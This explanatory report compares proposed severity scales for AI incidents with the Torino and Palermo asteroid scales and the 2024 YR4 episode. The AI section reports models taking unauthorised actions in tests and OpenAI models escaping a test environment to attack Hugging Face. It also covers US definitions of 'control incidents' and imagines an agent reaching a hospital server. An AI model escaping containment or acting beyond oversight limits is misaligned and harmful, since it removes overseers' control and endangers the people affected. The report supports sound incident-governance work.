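# Public rating scales for AI incidents and rare catastrophic events

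## What a rating scale measures and what counts as an AI incident

A public rating scale is a fixed set of levels that an agency or scientific body uses to tell people how serious a danger is. Nuclear authorities place incidents and accidents on a scale from 1 to 7, astronomers rate an asteroid that might strike Earth from 0 to 10, and weather services sort hurricanes into five categories. With these levels, people don't have to interpret radiation doses, orbital uncertainties or wind speeds, and they can compare events that happened decades apart. The scales matter most for dangers that are too rare for most people to judge from experience.

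No scale for AI incidents has that standing. Several bodies define, count or rate harmful events involving AI, but they use different criteria for which events to include.

### Scales for events and scales for hazards

An event scale rates something that has already happened. After a nuclear accident, officials choose a level based on how much radiation escaped, who received a dose and which safeguards failed. Earthquake magnitude and hurricane categories also rate events, but by physical strength rather than harm. Seismologists calculate magnitude from ground motion, and a magnitude 7 earthquake may crack a few desert roads or destroy much of a city. A hurricane's category depends only on its sustained wind speed, so a slow, wet Category 1 storm can drown more people than a fast Category 3. People often mistake these ratings for measures of damage. Anyone designing an event scale for AI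 must also choose whether to rate what a system did, such as how many computers it broke into, or the harm that resulted.

A hazard scale rates something that may happen, by its probability and its consequences. The Torino scale for asteroids combines the chance of a collision with the energy the impact would release. An asteroid's level can drop to zero after a few more nights of observation, even though the asteroid itself hasn't changed. Levels on an event scale can also change, but this happens when investigators correct their account of a past event. Forecasters come close to mixing the two kinds of scale when they predict that a storm will reach Category 4 at landfall. The category still indicates only wind speed, and forecasters have to give the chance of reaching it separately.

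The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. A committee now discusses and decides how many minutes or seconds to leave before midnight. Outsiders cannot recompute the setting from published figures, so how seriously people take it depends on how much they trust the committee.

### Severity, probability and risk

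Severity is how much harm an event did or would do, regardless of how likely it is. Risk combines severity and probability. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant. The risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area because an explosion there would hurt more people, even though it is no more likely to happen.

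The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Here are two imaginary threats:

| | Chance in any one year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Threat B | 1 in 1 million | 2 million | 2 |

A scale based only on expected harm would put both threats at the same level, even though Threat B is 100,000 times as severe. Threat A has about a 65% chance of striking at least once in a decade, so officials would soon have records to learn from. Threat B has about a 0.5% chance of striking at least once in 5,000 years, so nobody could estimate its probability by counting past cases. The one-in-a-million figure would have to come from a model and would reflect any errors in that model.

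### Levels, anchors and rates

Most scales of harm are ordinal, meaning that their levels are ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced. In a race, for example, the second-place runner may finish a tenth of a second behind the winner, and the third-place runner a full minute behind. Averages of ordinal levels have no clear meaning. If a bruise is level 1 and a death is level 5, one of each averages to level 3, which might be the level for a broken leg, although nobody broke a leg. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is an ordinal scale that grades reported AI incidents from Negligible to Catastrophic. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the taxonomy's values as ordinal ratings.

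Researchers who want totals or trends usually get round this problem by giving each level a numeric weight. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this for incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The number of incidents had levelled off, but the weighted total appeared to rise, with a p-value of 0.078, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Only three incidents were rated "Substantial", which had a weight of 10, and 96% were rated Negligible or Minor. Because the trend depends on so few cases, it could look different under other weights, and no measurement can determine which weights are right.

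On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. A rise of 10 decibels means ten times the sound intensity, and one whole step of earthquake magnitude means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy. Logarithmic scales suit dangers that range from trivial to enormous, because a few steps can cover a factor of millions. However, a reader who takes a 6 to be slightly worse than a 5 will badly underestimate the 6.

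An anchor is the written criterion or number that determines what belongs at a given level of a scale. Road-safety officials in the United States grade crashes on the KABCO scale, whose levels are death (K), incapacitating injury (A), non-incapacitating injury (B), possible injury (C) and property damage only (O). A police officer can apply the scale at the roadside, but it doesn't distinguish between a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills forty, since both are K.

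*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, covers far larger harms. Its scale has five levels, with anchors for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The top level, Catastrophic, requires more than one million deaths or an existential threat to humanity, so Threat B would fall there. For financial loss, the same level runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, a hundredfold range within one level. For privacy, the anchor is a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. Two raters with the same casualty figures will agree on the deaths, but they could still disagree about whether a particular state's surveillance is total.

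A base rate is how often events of a given size happen over a long period, without considering the details of any particular case. An insurer can use decades of claims to price fire cover for a house without inspecting its wiring. Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, and dividing the number of events by exposure gives a rate. A taxi firm with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a better record than a firm with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, even though it has had twice as many crashes.

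For AI, it is often hard to find an exposure figure that matches the use in question. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article from October 2026, rightly warns against treating this as the failure rate of commercial AI, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

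### The OECD's ladder of terms

The most widely shared vocabulary for AI incidents comes from the OECD, which set up an expert group on the subject in January 2023. The group drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. It deliberated for over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own summary. Perset and Aranda present the result as five working definitions, which first distinguish incidents, where harm actually occurs, from hazards, where harm is only potential.

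| Term | Harm | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | Actual | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | Actual | A death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible; a serious violation of those rights or laws; or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
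| AI disaster | Actual | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |
| AI hazard | Potential | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | Potential | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

Every AI disaster is also a serious AI incident, and every serious AI incident is an AI incident. The four headings of harm are broad. Health includes mental health. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation come under rights, and financial loss and damage to a company's reputation come under property. An AI system can cause an incident before it is released, for example if its developer infringes copyright by training it on proprietary material. Several small incidents can add up to a serious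 one.

The infrastructure test for a serious AI incident requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible, so a week-long power cut that ends with full repair would not meet it. The power cut would have to qualify another way, such as by causing a death or serious harm to property.

The ladder is a classification, and a rather coarse one when used as a rating. One death makes an event a serious AI incident, and so do five hundred deaths unless they also disrupt a community or society. "Serious" has no numerical threshold, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction free to define it. They list eleven possible dimensions for describing harm, including its geographic scale, reversibility and timeframe. For level of severity, they suggest formats ranging from "low, medium, high" to a numeric or alphabetical scale, without choosing one. The hazard terms don't involve a probability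 either, whereas an asteroid scale requires one. "Plausibly" covers anything from a likely outcome to a remote one.

### Where the near miss belongs

A near miss is an event that did no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. Perset and Aranda place near misses under AI hazards, because such events could have led to an incident. An AI hazard in the OECD's sense may therefore be an event that is already over, unlike the future collision that an asteroid scale rates. AI incidents and hazards can also overlap. A malfunction that costs someone a little money and nearly kills them is an AI incident because of the harm it did and, on a natural reading, a serious AI hazard because of the harm it could have done.

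Other record-keepers define an incident differently. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accept or reject submissions under rules that they keep extending, on the grounds that computing lacks the clear definitions of aviation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the database's working definition covers any alleged "harm or near harm event", so a near miss counts as an incident there. The database's total would differ from one under the OECD's definition even if both drew on the same news reports.

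US agencies have taken a third starting point, the breach of a limit. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. An agent here is an AI system that acts on its own through software tools. The event need not affect anyone outside the organisation. Actions that follow an instruction planted by an attacker, for instance in text hidden where the agent would read it, do not count as uninstructed. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

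Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and reaches a hospital's server, but engineers shut it down before it goes further and nobody is harmed. Under the US guidance, this is a control incident. Under the OECD's terms, it is probably an AI hazard, and a serious one if a patient could plausibly have died. The AI Incident Database could list it as an incident because it nearly caused harm. If the engineers had stopped the agent just before it left the test environment, the US term would be "control near-miss". Such an event can be worth recording for what it reveals about other systems. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a framework in which a near miss justifies an alert when it exposes a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share.

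### Why a common scale came under discussion in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There was no agreed public rating for the incident. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the immediate consequences limited but thought that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A rater would therefore have to choose between scoring the harm done and the harm narrowly avoided. The MIT AI Incident Tracker offered a public severity scale, but a language model assigns its ratings from voluntarily submitted reports, and they are not official findings. Eurasia Review complained that each serious episode was producing its own vocabulary, so that one company's "safety anomaly" might be another's "cyber incident". On 13 October, according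 to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, around 400 scientists asked for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, has argued that the recent cases mainly reflect engineering failures. An event scale could rate the harm without settling that dispute about causes. Participants in a NIST workshop in May had already discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA told organisations to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, and listed "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work.

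## The Torino and Palermo scales for asteroid impacts

Astronomers rate the threat from an asteroid on two scales. The Torino scale is meant for the public and uses whole numbers from 0 to 10. Specialists use the Palermo scale, whose values are decimals and can be negative. Both scales combine the probability of an impact with the energy it would release, but only the Palermo formula includes the time left before the impact and the rate at which similar objects hit Earth.

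### Binzel's design and the Turin workshop

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began thinking about a public rating for asteroids in the early 1990s. Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, recounts that he described the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan at a dinner in 1992 and prepared a presentation for a United Nations conference a few years later, but the idea did not catch on. In March 1998 the *New York Post* reported on an asteroid called 1997 XF11 under the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye", the kind of coverage Binzel wanted to prevent. A workshop of the International Astronomical Union in Turin (Torino in Italian) adopted his reworked scale in June 1999, and the union announced its endorsement on 22 July, according to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close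 encounters*.

An asteroid's Torino level depends on its probability of hitting Earth and the energy of the impact. The first few nights of observation leave a range of possible orbits for a new asteroid, and the impact probability is the share of that range in which it hits Earth. The energy depends on the asteroid's mass and speed, and astronomers express it in megatons. One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* compares the impact of an asteroid the size of a basketball court to a one-megaton nuclear bomb, and puts the energy of a kilometre-wide asteroid at tens of thousands of times that.

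This table condenses the current wording in NASA's *Torino Scale*:

| Level | Chance of impact | Consequence if it hits | Advice or average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (white) | Effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter | Rarely any damage | None |
| 1 (green) | Extremely unlikely | Not specified | No cause for public attention |
| 2 (yellow) | Very unlikely | Not specified | Attention by astronomers only |
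| 3 (yellow) | 1% or more | Localised destruction | Public attention if less than 10 years away |
| 4 (yellow) | 1% or more | Regional devastation | Public attention if less than 10 years away |
| 5 (orange) | Serious but uncertain | Regional devastation | Government planning may be warranted if less than 10 years away |
| 6 (orange) | Serious but uncertain | Global catastrophe | Government planning may be warranted if less than 30 years away |
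| 7 (orange) | Unprecedented but uncertain threat this century | Global catastrophe | International planning |
| 8 (red) | Certain | Localised destruction | Once per 50 to several thousand years |
| 9 (red) | Certain | Regional devastation | Once per 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| 10 (red) | Certain | Global climatic catastrophe | Once per 100,000 years or less often |

*The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (Binzel, 2000) ties the probability threshold for level 1 to the chance that an object of the same size will hit Earth in any given year, so a large asteroid reaches level 1 at a lower probability than a small one. For an object about 60 metres across, the threshold seems to be near 0.05%. The first estimates for 2024 YR4, an asteroid of that size, were close to this threshold and within 20% of each other. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) records that two European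 monitoring systems rated it level 1 while NASA's rated it 0.

Levels 3 and 4 both start at a 1% chance of impact and differ in the impact's energy. Borzych puts the minimum diameter for level 3 at about 50 metres. At levels 8 to 10, where impact is "certain" (a probability above 99%), the level depends only on how much damage the impact could do.

### The rewording

The first version of the Torino scale alarmed people, which was the opposite of what Binzel intended. It described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers understood this to mean they should keep tracking an object with a tiny chance of hitting Earth, but other readers thought it meant scientists were worried.

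After nearly a year of consultation, astronomers published new wording for the Torino scale in late 2004. Level 1 became "a routine discovery", and levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". They also added that further observations would most likely bring the rating down to 0. The calculations stayed the same, Binzel told MIT News (*Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*). He had followed complaints about the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which gave people no guidance on what to do or when to worry, and he tried to address the same complaints about his own scale.

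In December 2004 the asteroid now called Apophis reached level 4, the highest Torino rating so far, with about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2029. Further tracking had lowered it to level 1 by the following April. Binzel pointed out to Rayl that the level 4 description was right that a lower rating was the most likely outcome. This supports the wording's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the public found the new version less frightening.

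### Why specialists wanted another scale

Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, considered the Torino scale suitable for the public but awkward for sorting large numbers of predicted impacts. The level does not depend on the impact date, so a threat 90 days away gets the same number as one 90 years away. The scale is officially undefined for impacts more than a century ahead.

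Whole-number levels also hide large differences in risk. Chesley and colleagues list a possible impact by 1997 XF11 in 2040 and one by a much smaller object, 2000 SG344, in 2030, both at level 1. When each is compared with the ordinary risk from objects of its size, the 1997 XF11 case was about 140 times as serious. Conversely, two almost identical cases on either side of a boundary get different levels. Ratings can even skip a level. The rating for 2024 YR4 went straight from 1 to 3 when its impact probability passed 1%.

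An object that would release less than one megaton of energy gets a 0 on the Torino scale, however likely it is to hit. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about half a megaton, damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. It would have been rated 0 even if astronomers had predicted the impact with certainty.

Chesley and colleagues proposed a continuous scale for professional use. They named it after Palermo, where they had first presented it in 2001 and an observatory had discovered the first asteroid. Binzel had already suggested the same ratio for specialists in his 2000 paper.

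### The Palermo formula

NASA's explanatory page, *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, gives the calculation:

PS = log₁₀( P / (f × T) )

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons. The background frequency, f, is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy. Multiplying f by T gives the number expected by the date of the possible impact, which for rare impacts is almost the same as the chance of at least one. Dividing P by this number compares the asteroid's risk with the background risk, and the logarithm of that ratio is the Palermo value.

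A Palermo value of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as a random impact of at least the same energy before the predicted date. At −2 it is 1% as likely, and at +2 it is 100 times as likely. According to NASA, events with values below −2 have no likely consequences, those from −2 to 0 merit careful monitoring, and those with positive values generally merit some concern.

Chesley and colleagues also justified the ratio in terms of energy. They divided an impact's expected energy (its probability times its energy) by the energy that impacts of similar size would deliver, on average, over the same years. This ratio equals P / (f × T) if "similar" covers energies from about 1/1.87 to 1.87 times that of the predicted impact. The Palermo value can therefore be read in terms of either probability or energy.

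An extreme case shows the effect of T most clearly. Chesley and colleagues considered Eros, a large asteroid with roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, whereas none of the 23 objects in their tables exceeds about 6 megatons. Yet its Palermo value is only −3.9, because the chance of a random impact at least as energetic as an Eros impact over those million years is about 0.8%, roughly 8,000 times the chance that Eros will hit.

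An asteroid can have several possible impact dates. To combine them on the Palermo scale, astronomers add the ratios for all the dates and take the logarithm of the sum. For 1997 XF11, the most serious single date had a value of −0.45, and all the dates together gave −0.34.

### 2024 YR4 under two base rates

On 18 February 2025, NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 peaked at a 3.1% chance of impact on 22 December 2032, about 7.8 years later. The calculation below uses an energy of 7.7 megatons. An object about 55 metres across would release that much if it had a typical asteroid density and hit at 17 kilometres per second, the impact speed Borzych gives.

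With these numbers, the Palermo formula implies one impact of at least this energy about every 170 years. Farnocchia (2025), who calculates orbits for NASA, gave a much longer average interval of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. That figure is from *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, a set of slides for the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observations and alerts.

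| Step | With the Palermo formula's f | With one impact per 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly background frequency, f | 0.00586 | 0.0002 |
| Impacts expected in 7.8 years, f × T | 0.0457 | 0.00156 |
| Ratio, 0.031 / (f × T) | 0.68 | 19.9 |
| Palermo value | −0.17 | +1.30 |

With the standard formula, 2024 YR4 posed about two-thirds of the background risk, which put it in the band for careful monitoring. With the longer interval, it posed about 20 times the background risk, well inside the band for concern. The chance of an impact is 3.1% in both columns, and the Torino level is 3 in both because the 1% threshold doesn't depend on a base rate.

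Changing the base rate shifts the Palermo value by almost 1.5, more than the other uncertainties do. On the day of the peak, the two European centres estimated the impact probability at 2.8% and 2.3%. Using the lowest of the three estimates instead of the highest lowers the Palermo value by only 0.13. Early size estimates ranged from 40 to 90 metres, which would give values from about −0.5 to +0.35 at the same density and speed.

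Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* gives the peak Palermo value of Apophis as 1.10, the record. The +1.30 for 2024 YR4 doesn't break that record, because astronomers used the standard formula for f to calculate the Apophis value and a different one for 2024 YR4. Palermo values are comparable only when they are calculated with the same formula for f.

### The evidence behind the base rate

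The Palermo formula is based mainly on evidence from craters. Chesley and colleagues fitted a simple curve to impact frequencies that Clark Chapman and David Morrison had published in 1994. Those frequencies came from a 1983 estimate by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, based largely on craters on the Moon. The Moon preserves a very long record of impacts because it has no weather to erase its craters. To turn that record into an impact rate for Earth, researchers have to estimate the age of the Moon's surface and the energy needed to make a crater of each size. They also have to allow for Earth's stronger gravity, which pulls in more objects.

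Craters on Earth are a poorer guide to small impacts because erosion wears them away and most stony objects a few tens of metres across break up in the air without leaving one. The object that flattened forest at Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 exploded in the air, as did the one over Chelyabinsk.

Telescope surveys count the asteroids themselves, but they haven't found most of the small ones. The ATLAS survey photographs the whole sky every night to a depth that Borzych equates with objects about 50 metres across, yet it discovered 2024 YR4 only two days after the asteroid's closest approach. Borzych expects two newer instruments, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. Until then, any estimate of the total depends on correcting for the objects that surveys have missed.

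Sizes are uncertain too, because telescopes usually measure brightness rather than diameter, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. For an asteroid as bright as 2024 YR4, the usual conversion gives a diameter of about 35 metres if the surface is very reflective and 90 metres if it is very dark. Darker asteroids tend to be less dense, which makes the impact energy less uncertain than the diameter. Chesley and colleagues estimated that brightness alone usually determines an asteroid's mass to within a factor of about two.

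US government satellites detect fireballs worldwide, providing direct records of the smallest objects. Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux* reports that a car-sized rock enters the atmosphere about once a year and a house-sized one every few decades. Betzler (2025), in *Statistical and probabilistic analysis of meteor and superbolide observations*, used the satellite data to estimate that about 2.9 fireballs worldwide release a kiloton or more each year. Car-sized rocks arrive often enough for a good count, but the same record can contain only a handful of house-sized ones, and researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the rate for anything larger.

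The next table compares the Palermo formula with other figures, including two from *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of an older report on asteroid surveys.

| Impact | Palermo formula | Other estimate | Source of the other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton or more | 7.5 a year | 2.9 a year | Betzler |
| 10 metres, about 0.1 megatons | Every 5 years | Every 10 years | *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* |
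| 2024 YR4's size, about 7.7 megatons | Every 170 years | Every 5,000 years | Farnocchia |
| 100 metres, about 100 megatons | Every 1,300 years | Several times per 1,000 years | *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* |

The formula gives about twice the other rate for the smallest objects and nearly 30 times Farnocchia's rate for objects like 2024 YR4. Farnocchia's slides don't show how the 5,000 years was derived, so the exact cause of the gap is unclear. Part of it probably comes from using one smooth curve for everything from fireballs to global catastrophes, since such a curve can be adequate overall but far off in a particular size range.

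Estimates for objects of 20 to 100 metres are much less certain towards the upper end. For a Chelyabinsk-sized object of about 20 metres, the formula gives one impact every 19 years, close to the "every few decades" that Western Meteor Group reports for a house-sized object. At 60 to 100 metres, the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The estimates from *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* and Farnocchia can't both be right, since 100-metre objects must hit less often than 60-metre ones. NASA's text for level 8 gives a range of one impact every 50 years to one every several thousand years, which covers most of this disagreement.

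Farnocchia also concluded from his interval that a 1% impact probability for an object of this size is a "1-in-50 year event". If the probabilities are accurate, about one in every hundred objects that reach 1% will hit Earth, so warnings should be about 100 times as common as impacts. By the same reasoning, the Palermo formula's 170 years would imply a warning every 1.7 years. Borzych counts only two objects at level 3 or above in 25 years, 2024 YR4 and Apophis, which is more than five times as wide. This is only weak evidence for the longer interval, because surveys have missed many objects that would have set off a warning.

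### What each scale leaves out, and why astronomers keep both

Because the Torino level does not include the date of a possible impact, Binzel recommended that astronomers always report the two together. The 2004 wording partly accounts for the date. At level 3, NASA's text recommends public attention only if the encounter is less than a decade away, but a headline that gives only the level omits this distinction.

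The Palermo scale includes the time until a possible impact, but it is very hard for most people to read. Chesley and colleagues never intended it for the public. World Wide Words' *Palermo scale* complained in 2002 that newspapers now had "yet another incomprehensible number to quote", and that a negative value seemed to imply a less than zero chance of impact. Its example was an asteroid rated −1.28. To understand that rating, a reader would have to know that 10 to the power of −1.28 is about 0.05, which means the asteroid was about 5% as threatening as the background risk.

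Neither scale accounts for how many people live where the asteroid would land. A 60-metre object gets the same rating whether its possible impact points lie in the open ocean or across several large cities. NASA (2026) estimates the number of people affected with a separate model that simulates the blast, heat and tsunami from many possible impacts.

The two scales usually agree about which cases deserve notice. Chesley and colleagues suggested as a rough rule that an impact a few decades away with a Palermo value above −2 will have a Torino level of at least 1. In their 2002 table, eight of the 11 cases above −2 had a Torino level of at least 1. The other three had a level of 0 because their impact dates were close, which raises the Palermo value but doesn't affect the Torino level.

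Binzel argues for keeping both scales because they serve different purposes. He compared the Torino scale to a decoder ring, because astronomers have done the interpretation in advance and anyone can look up what a 1 means, whereas a scientist still has to explain a Palermo value. The Palermo scale is useful to scientists mainly for predicted impacts that fall below the level of public interest. Nearly all predicted impacts have a Torino level of 0, so observers need Palermo values to rank them and decide which to track first. Palermo values can also prompt scientists to check a result before publishing it. When the first Palermo value for 2024 YR4 came out above −2, the three monitoring teams in the United States and Europe notified one another and verified their calculations before posting the result.

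## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and how the risk tables are updated

Three teams keep tables of asteroids that could hit Earth and recalculate the odds as new observations come in. In early 2025, their estimates for the asteroid 2024 YR4 climbed for weeks to about 3%, then fell almost to zero in six days. An impact probability often rises as astronomers learn more about an orbit, even when the asteroid is going to miss, so the higher estimates were not mistakes.

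### The three tables

NASA's table comes from Sentry, software that its Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed in 2002. The original version could calculate a newly discovered asteroid's chance of hitting Earth over the next 100 years in under an hour. According to NASA, the successor, Sentry-II, can do this rapidly for all known near-Earth asteroids, including some special cases the first version could not handle.

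The European Space Agency (ESA) runs a system called Aegis and publishes the results as a risk list. ESA's *Risk list* contained 2,203 asteroids on 5 November 2026, compared with the 1,743 reported in ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025). The list includes any asteroid with a calculated impact probability above zero. Each entry gives the asteroid's size and speed, along with the date and impact probability of the approach to Earth with the highest Palermo value. Most of the sizes are estimates based on brightness, which the list marks with an asterisk.

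ESA's main list covers the next 100 years. ESA's *Help* page describes a second list for possible impacts after that, which have no Torino level. The asteroid 1950 DA, which might hit Earth in 2880, reached a Palermo value of +0.17 in 2002, higher than 2024 YR4 ever reached.

The third system is NEODyS, which is run independently in Italy. All three teams work from the same observations, but they use different methods and decide separately which measurements to trust. Comparing results helps them find errors, and if one system goes down, the others can keep running. In January 2025, wildfires forced JPL to close and shut down its servers for the first time in decades. Borzych, who reviewed the 2024 YR4 episode for NASA, writes that Farnocchia kept working on the asteroid from his home in Idaho while colleagues in other states restored the systems.

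### From a new observation to a new rating

An update to the tables goes through five steps:

1. An observatory measures the asteroid's position against the background stars. It sends the measurement, ideally with a margin of error, to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects such data from all over the world and publishes them.
2. Each team refits the orbit to all the measurements so far. Analysts give less weight to measurements without a margin of error and leave out any that look biased, such as those made with outdated star catalogues.
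3. Many slightly different orbits still fit the data. The team projects them forward to get the new impact probability, counting the best-fitting orbits most heavily. Astronomers call a possible orbit that hits Earth a "virtual impactor".
4. The software converts the new probability into a Torino level and a Palermo value, and the teams check one another's results before posting a Palermo value above −2.
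5. When a new fit leaves no virtual impactors in the next 100 years, the asteroid comes off the table. ESA's *Removed from Risk List* keeps a record of the removal date and the last impact probability, and NASA's *Removed Objects* is a similar list for Sentry.

Removing an asteroid from the risk tables depends on new data. If astronomers lose track of a small asteroid, it can stay on the tables for years, until someone happens to find it again.

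### Why the probability rises before it falls

Suppose an asteroid will cross a line through Earth on a certain date. Astronomers know only that it will cross within a certain window, and every position there is equally likely. Earth is 12,700 km wide, so if Earth lies inside the window, the chance of an impact is 12,700 km divided by the window's width.

| Width of the window | Is Earth inside it? | Chance of impact |
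|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | Yes | 1.3% |
| 400,000 km | Yes | 3.2% |
| 100,000 km | Yes | 12.7% |
| Any width | No | 0 |

New observations narrow the window of paths the asteroid could take. While Earth stays inside that window, it takes up a larger share of it, so the impact probability rises. Once Earth is outside, the probability is zero. The probability would keep rising towards 100% only if the asteroid were on course to hit.

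On average, though, astronomers should expect the probability to stay the same. When the window narrows from 1,000,000 km to 400,000 km, there is roughly a 40% chance that Earth is still inside it and the probability rises to 3.2%, and a 60% chance that the probability drops to zero. These outcomes average out to the original 1.3%. If the window narrows by only a tenth, there is about a 90% chance of a small rise and a 10% chance of a drop to zero. The probability for a typical asteroid that misses can therefore rise slightly several times before it drops to zero.

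In real cases, the probability falls over several days instead of vanishing at once, because positions near the middle of the window are usually more likely than those at the edges. Earth's gravity also pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. By Borzych's figures, 2024 YR4 would have approached at 13 km per second and hit at 17 km per second, so Earth was effectively a target about 30% wider than its actual diameter.

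### 2024 YR4 from discovery to all-clear

These are the main dates, with NASA's probabilities for an impact on 22 December 2032:

| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid |
| 29 December | Slightly higher | NASA raised it from Torino level 0 to level 1 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA and ESA met to assess the rising probability |
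| 27 January | Just over 1% | All three teams moved it to level 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaked |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halved it |
| 20 February | 0.28% | It fell below the 1% needed for level 3 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA sent out closing notices |

The three teams' estimates did not always agree as the impact probability rose. Shortly after 21 January, NASA put the chance at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. The analysts met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted the data and which measurements they had rejected. According to Farnocchia's slides, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1% at the same time. This avoided a repeat of December, when the public tables had briefly shown different Torino levels. Because of this coordination, the matching results on 27 January were not fully independent,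 although each team kept its own method.

Astronomers had limited time to settle the question because the asteroid was moving away and getting fainter. In its formal notice, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) expected it to be too faint to see from Earth after early April 2025 and until June 2028. Moonlight also interrupted observations for about a week in February. When they resumed, just two new position measurements, one from each of two telescopes, raised the estimate to its 3.1% peak. Data from a third telescope the same evening lowered it to 2.5%, and it continued to fall.

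NASA explained in *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* that the range of the asteroid's possible positions had moved away from Earth. On 4 February, Farnocchia had shown other astronomers his simulations of how the impact probability might change. It was likely to drop below 0.1% before the asteroid became too faint to observe, but in the worst case it would exceed 20%.

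### What crossing 1% obliged NASA and the warning network to do

A 1% chance of impact put an asteroid as large as 2024 YR4 at Torino level 3 and triggered two sets of notifications. A 2017 NASA directive requires the agency's planetary defence office to alert NASA's leaders and other parts of the US government, though the office has broad discretion over timing. On the evening of 28 January, the office wrote to the White House science office, the emergency management agency, the Space Force and the State Department, among others. The email to NASA's leaders included the sentence "This is not an exercise."

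The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) must issue a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. On 29 January it notified the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies that would recommend how to respond in space, about 2024 YR4. This was its first such notification outside an exercise. The UN office informed member states the next day.

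IAWN's size threshold for warnings is 10 metres, so it would warn governments about an object like the Chelyabinsk asteroid even though the object would rate 0 on the Torino scale.

Space agencies had no comparable duty to prepare a mission. The advisory group's guidelines suggest starting to plan when an object over 50 metres across has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years. 2024 YR4 appeared to meet all three conditions, but on 5 February the group decided it was too early to make specific recommendations. It chose to wait until the asteroid faded from view, because by then astronomers would have the best data they could get before 2028, and waiting would cause little delay. NASA had also found that starting mitigation planning at level 1, as its exercises usually did, was too early in practice.

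### Apophis and 2004 VD17

Only two other asteroids have gone above level 1.

| | Apophis | 2004 VD17 | 2024 YR4 |
|---|---|---|---|
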